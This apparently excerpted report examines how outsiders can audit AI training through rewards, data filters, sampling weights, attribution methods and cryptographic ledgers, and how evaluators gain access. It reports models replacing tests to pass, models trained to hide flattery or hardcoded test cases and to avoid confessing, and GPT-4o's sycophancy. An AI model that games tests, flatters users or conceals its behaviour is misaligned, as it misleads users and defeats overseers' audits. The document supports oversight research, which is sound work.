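Weighting chance outcomes comes closest to changing the reward because it changes the average the agent is trying to learn. Prioritized replay without full correction is similar, because its sampling implies a different loss. In the cliff example, however, a designer could not have written the equivalent reward in advance.

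Weighting states matters when they share parameters, as in the example of two states with a single value estimate. It can also matter when a model has plenty of capacity but the data are ambiguous. In CoinRun, training on new levels could teach the agent about the coin, but changing the reward on the old levels could not. Similarly, rewarding good answers about virology can't supply facts that appear only in deleted documents.

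Deleting examples of a behaviour makes it less likely only indirectly, because the model imitates the examples that remain. In the lever example, filtering out failed pulls lowered the share of left pulls from a half to a third because the remaining examples favoured the right lever. If the designer had deleted every left pull, imitation would have driven that share toward zero. But if the data show no other response to the same situation, deletion leaves the model's existing habit unchanged.

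*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that training directly against bad responses can make a model fail catastrophically, because the objective has no upper limit and training can keep lowering the probability of those responses indefinitely. Removing them from the data gives the objective an upper limit. But it also keeps the model closer to the policy that produced the data, so the model can improve less before it needs new attempts to learn from.

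## What an outsider can check

An outsider who reads only the reward function will miss any change in the weights on the training data. Those weights may be harder to check than rewards, depending on whether the developer recorded them, whether an outsider can recompute them and predict their effect, and who has access to the records.

### Applying the four tests

Access depends mostly on the developer. The other three tests depend on the method:

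| Method | Written down | Recomputable | Effect predictable | Records an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | Yes | Yes | Partly | Reward code, test environment, attempts with their scores |
| Learned reward model | Only its training data and instructions | Yes, with its parameters | Poorly | Every version of the model, its training data, attempts with their scores |
| Fixed data filter | Yes, apart from any classifier | Yes, with the unfiltered collection | Partly, and best for facts | The filter, the unfiltered collection, a list of removed and repeated items |
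| Weights that depend on the learner's state | Only the rule | Only with the learner's state at each step | Poorly | Every draw with its multiplier, dropped items, saved copies of the learner |

A hand-written reward is the easiest to read, because anyone with the code and a record of an attempt can work out what the attempt earned. Predicting what a model will learn from the reward is harder. In Wong and colleagues' programming exercises, an outsider couldn't tell from the reward rule that a model could replace the tests, and would have to examine the test environment too. They would also need to know the training algorithm, because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group.

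Developers often use a learned reward model instead, a separate network trained on people's judgements to score answers. They can publish the judgements and the instructions they gave the judges, but nobody can tell from the network's parameters what standard it learned. An outsider who has the parameters can still rescore any answer and compare the scores of two answers that differ in only one respect.

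An outsider can read a blocklist as easily as a hand-written reward. A classifier is harder to read, but it makes one decision per document, and the developer can list those decisions. The outsider needs the unfiltered collection to rerun the filter, because the filtered collection doesn't show what was removed.

Weights that depend on the learner's state are the hardest to check. The rule for prioritized replay fits on one line, but the chance of drawing an experience depends on how wrong the agent was the last time it replayed that experience. To recompute the weights, an outsider would need the learner's parameters at every step. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it at 10,000 steps would take about 140 terabytes.

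Recording the draws themselves takes much less storage. A run with 10 million updates of 32 experiences each makes 320 million draws, and an identifier and a multiplier for each would fit in about 4 gigabytes. An outsider could use this log to check how much weight each experience received, but not whether the stated rule produced it. The developer would also have to keep any attempts that a monitor dropped, since they never appear in an update.

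### Reading data and reading rewards

Data is especially useful to an auditor because people can read it. In Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data, 1.2% of the examples were cheats, so an outsider who read 300 at random would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one. Testing the fine-tuned models would have revealed little. If only one example in 10,000 were a cheat, the outsider would have to read about 36,000 for the same chance, a task better suited to a language model.

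An outsider can also check whether a filter removed harmless documents or kept harmful ones. The strongest filter in *Deep Ignorance*, a blocklist, removed roughly 34 million documents. Reading a random sample of a few hundred would show about how many were harmless, and reading a sample of the documents it kept would show what it missed.

Publishing the full list of removed documents may be unwise, however, because it would help an attacker find text for retraining the filtered model. Only a small group that the developer trusts with the list can therefore safely check such a filter.

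The argument for rewards is that they put the designer's aim in one place. If a racing reward gives 100 points for arriving and −20 for crashing, a reader can see what the designer wanted and how much each outcome mattered. A reader can't tell the aim from a list of deleted documents, since a developer may delete a text because it is dangerous, badly written, duplicated or under copyright. An outsider can also test a reward on invented cases without waiting for a model to produce them.

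But the reward function does not always contain the whole aim. In RARE, for example, the probability of reaching the goal affects only the weights on starting states. Reading the data can also leave gaps, because lists of numbers that carry a hidden trait can pass a filter. Auditing experiments give some idea of how much these gaps matter.

### Auditing with and without the training data

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how much different kinds of access help an auditor. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4 working as an agent, examined eight models fine-tuned for harmful purposes and five with harmless fine-tuning, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers chose difficult cases, in which each training example looked harmless by itself. They audited each model 20 times with each combination of tools.

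The middle column of the table gives the probability that a harmful model gets a higher score than a harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives the share of audits that caught a harmful model when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of the audits of harmless ones.

| What the auditor could use | Probability of ranking correctly | Detection at 1% false alarms |
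|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| The training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| The training data and questions | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| The training data, questions and a safety test adapted to the data | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| All tools | 0.811 | 56.2% |

Reading the data was by far the most useful single form of access, while questioning the models alone was hardly better than guessing. Some models misbehaved only on particular prompts, and the auditor could work out from the data which prompts to try. Data alone was less helpful when the harmful examples were rare or showed no visible sign of harm, as in subliminal learning.

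The last column is less reliable than the middle one because each combination had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. With one combination of tools, detection rose from 4.2% to 59.5% when the threshold allowed five false alarms instead of one.

An outsider without the training data has to use a model's behaviour or internal activations to infer what it learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, hardcoding test cases or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They tested the agent with 13 sets of tools,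 none of which included the training data.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many openings of raw text for the model under investigation to continue. Tools for examining internal activations helped with only some models, and never as much as the best external tools. For example, one internal tool showed that the model with hardcoded test cases was sensitive to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent did not use this and instead asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

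The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. They instilled each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. To stop the models confessing, they either fine-tuned them on discreet answers or used KTO, which also trains against answers that reveal the behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and discreet answers, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained with demonstrations and KTO. Models trained with KTO also confessed less often. Training against unwanted answers seems to hide a behaviour better than imitating good ones does, which makes auditing harder if the unwanted answers are confessions.

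In one case, the agent found a hidden behaviour by recovering part of the training data. The behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and the agent rarely discovered it through chat. A tool that made the models write the user's side of a conversation produced conversations with users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Someone reading the training conversations would have seen the same pattern directly.

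These two studies set different tasks, so their success rates are not comparable. Both also used narrow fine-tuning to produce the behaviour being audited, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make it easier to audit than behaviour that emerges from a model's whole training. Neither study gave an auditor the reward function, so they show that seeing the data helps, but not whether it helps more than seeing the reward.

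### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Having the data does not tell an outsider which parts of it caused a behaviour. *Data attribution* methods try to estimate this. Many of them start from a question about emphasis: if the developer had given document $d$ slightly more weight, how much lower would the loss on answer $q$ be? The standard estimate, called an *influence function*, is

$$\tau(d,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

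The two gradients are large and aligned when learning the document would also help with the answer. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. It has too many entries to compute for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested these methods on invented facts, which a model could learn only from the researchers' own documents. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 50 facts at a time and checked whether each method ranked the right documents first. When each fact had a single document, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%. A more robust method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test question reduced TRAK's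 score almost to zero. A plain keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

The usual loss was part of the problem. Its gradient for a token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact and predicts the key word with 99% probability, that word contributes only a hundredth of what it would without this factor, and the method then averages it with the rest of the document. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens. For the six methods where they could make both changes, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

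They also ran a more demanding test on an existing set of real facts. They deleted the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. Deleting the largest number of documents lowered accuracy by 8% with standard TRAK and by 40% after the correction to the loss. For EK-FAC, the two changes together raised the drop from 30% to 46%. Even the best method therefore left much of the targeted knowledge in the model.

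*DATE-LM* (2025) used planted errors, such as changing Italy to Canada. After the researchers deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retrained, the model repeated the errors less often when attribution methods had ranked the examples than when simpler baselines had. Results also depend on how a question is worded. In *DataDignity* (2026), the best method's recall among its ten top-ranked documents was 77.2% for plainly worded questions, averaged over nine models, but 44.4% when the researchers disguised the wording.

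All these tests concern facts with known sources. Habits such as flattery are harder to trace, because they may come from thousands of documents that each contribute a little. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that there is no practical way to establish the correct sources of open-ended text, since one passage can combine facts, style and structure from many of them. Its retraining check covered only four passages.

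Attribution is also little help in finding out what a filter removed. It can score only the documents it is given, so a text that the developer filtered out and did not keep will never appear in the ranking.

### Proving which data a developer used

An outsider who receives a dataset still has to trust that it is the one the developer used. Cryptographers have proposed ways to reduce the need for that trust. Most begin with a *commitment*, a short code that the developer computes from the data before training. If anyone changes the data later, the code no longer matches.

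*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) extends this to a ledger of the whole training run. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer records which documents were in the batch, how the model scored on a validation set, and a commitment to its new parameters. Each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. An auditor checks that the chain is intact, the documents match the original commitment, the first and last parameters are correct, and the recorded results are consistent.

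This ledger would reveal many changes of emphasis. The number of times a document appears gives its sampling weight, and a deleted document never appears. The ledger also preserves the order in which the model sees its examples, which can alter what it learns. But it doesn't record multipliers on the loss. If a developer tripled the loss on mathematics texts without drawing them more often, the document counts would stay the same. The auditor's checks also don't show that the listed documents produced the new parameters, so a developer could record false batches from the start.

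A *zero-knowledge proof* can close the second gap. It lets a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs for fine-tuning a small addition to a public model. The system can enforce quotas on data sources and lets an auditor replay the selection of batches. Each training step takes about 17 to 31 seconds to prove. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related system, ZkAudit, in which the developer proves that training on the committed data produced the committed model. Auditors can later request calculations on the data and the model without seeing either. In principle, they could ask how many documents contain a given term.

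Proofs of this kind still require too much computation to cover the training of a large model from scratch, so *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves something simpler. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor picks some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For the operations the researchers measured, the proof took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the computation it requires does not depend on how long the training lasted.

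Proof of a model's loss on particular documents could provide only indirect evidence of which data the developer used. If a developer claims to have removed virology papers, an auditor could choose some and ask for proof of the model's loss on them. A low loss would cast doubt on the claim. A high loss would be consistent with it but would not confirm it, since the model could have been trained on other virology papers or have learned little from the chosen ones.

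### How OpenAI traced two unwanted habits

OpenAI has published accounts of two habits its models picked up in training. In both cases, the company took time to find the cause even though it had all the records.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed one change at a time.

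If this diagnosis is right, an outsider could have inspected each reward signal separately and found nothing wrong. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 3 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal is weighted at 80% and user ratings at 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.2 points. At 70% and 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own. Changing the weights counts as reward modification because it changes the total attached to each answer. So even a reward may be spread across several signals and their weights, and a developer would have to disclose how it combines them.

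OpenAI's standard tests also missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. A few expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody had a specific test for flattery. As an immediate fix, OpenAI edited the system prompt on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous model the next day. Neither step changed the reward or the data. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training techniques.

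The second case was less serious, and OpenAI traced it further. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. Responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

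OpenAI then took tasks from reinforcement learning and compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured answers containing these words in 76.2% of the datasets. This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate without the prompt. OpenAI also searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many more examples. It describes a loop in which the reward encourages the habit, the model's answers become training data, and the next round of fine-tuning strengthens the habit.

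To fix the problem, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures, filtered out training examples that mentioned them, and withdrew the personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, as a stopgap. The account gives no separate results for the reward change and the data filtering, so outsiders cannot tell from it which mattered more.

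An outsider would have needed both the reward signal and the fine-tuning data to reach the same explanation. The published part of the Nerdy prompt asks for playful language and doesn't mention goblins, so reading it would not have been enough. With access to the reward signal, an outsider could have found the preference by scoring pairs of answers, but only if they already suspected it. Counting the mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data would not have explained where they came from. Users noticed the symptom in both cases, but only OpenAI had the records needed to look for the cause.

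### What developers disclose, and to whom

European law now requires some public disclosure about training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025) sets out what the Commission calls a common minimal baseline. Providers of general-purpose models must complete the Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before they put a model on the European market. Its general section covers the provider, the model, the types of data and the overall size of the training data.

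None of those headings mentions sampling weights, and the overall size of the training data does not show how often the model trained on each source or how much a filter removed.

Independent evaluators can see more than the public, but their access has varied widely. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied two versions of the model, its unedited reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. These did not include training data or reward functions, and OpenAI had to approve the published report.

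METR's earlier arrangement with Anthropic was also narrow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.

Anthropic widened this access in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and gives "compute or training information" as examples of commercially sensitive material. Sampling weights are training information, so they are probably commercially sensitive too. An evaluator may be able to see them, but the public would have to rely on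 the evaluator's conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research, not how it trains its models. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly where the gap is but cannot check the reasoning. A developer could make the same objection to publishing its data mixture, since a good one would also help competitors.

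OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

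The assessors' plans also differ in how closely they examine the training process. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Good tests might detect the effects of a harmful change in data emphasis, but they would not identify the change itself.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. One of their four topics is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo does not mention samplers or data weights in its list of topics, but incentives in training depend on these as well as on the reward. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, so Apollo could report whether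 it was able to examine the samplers and data weights.
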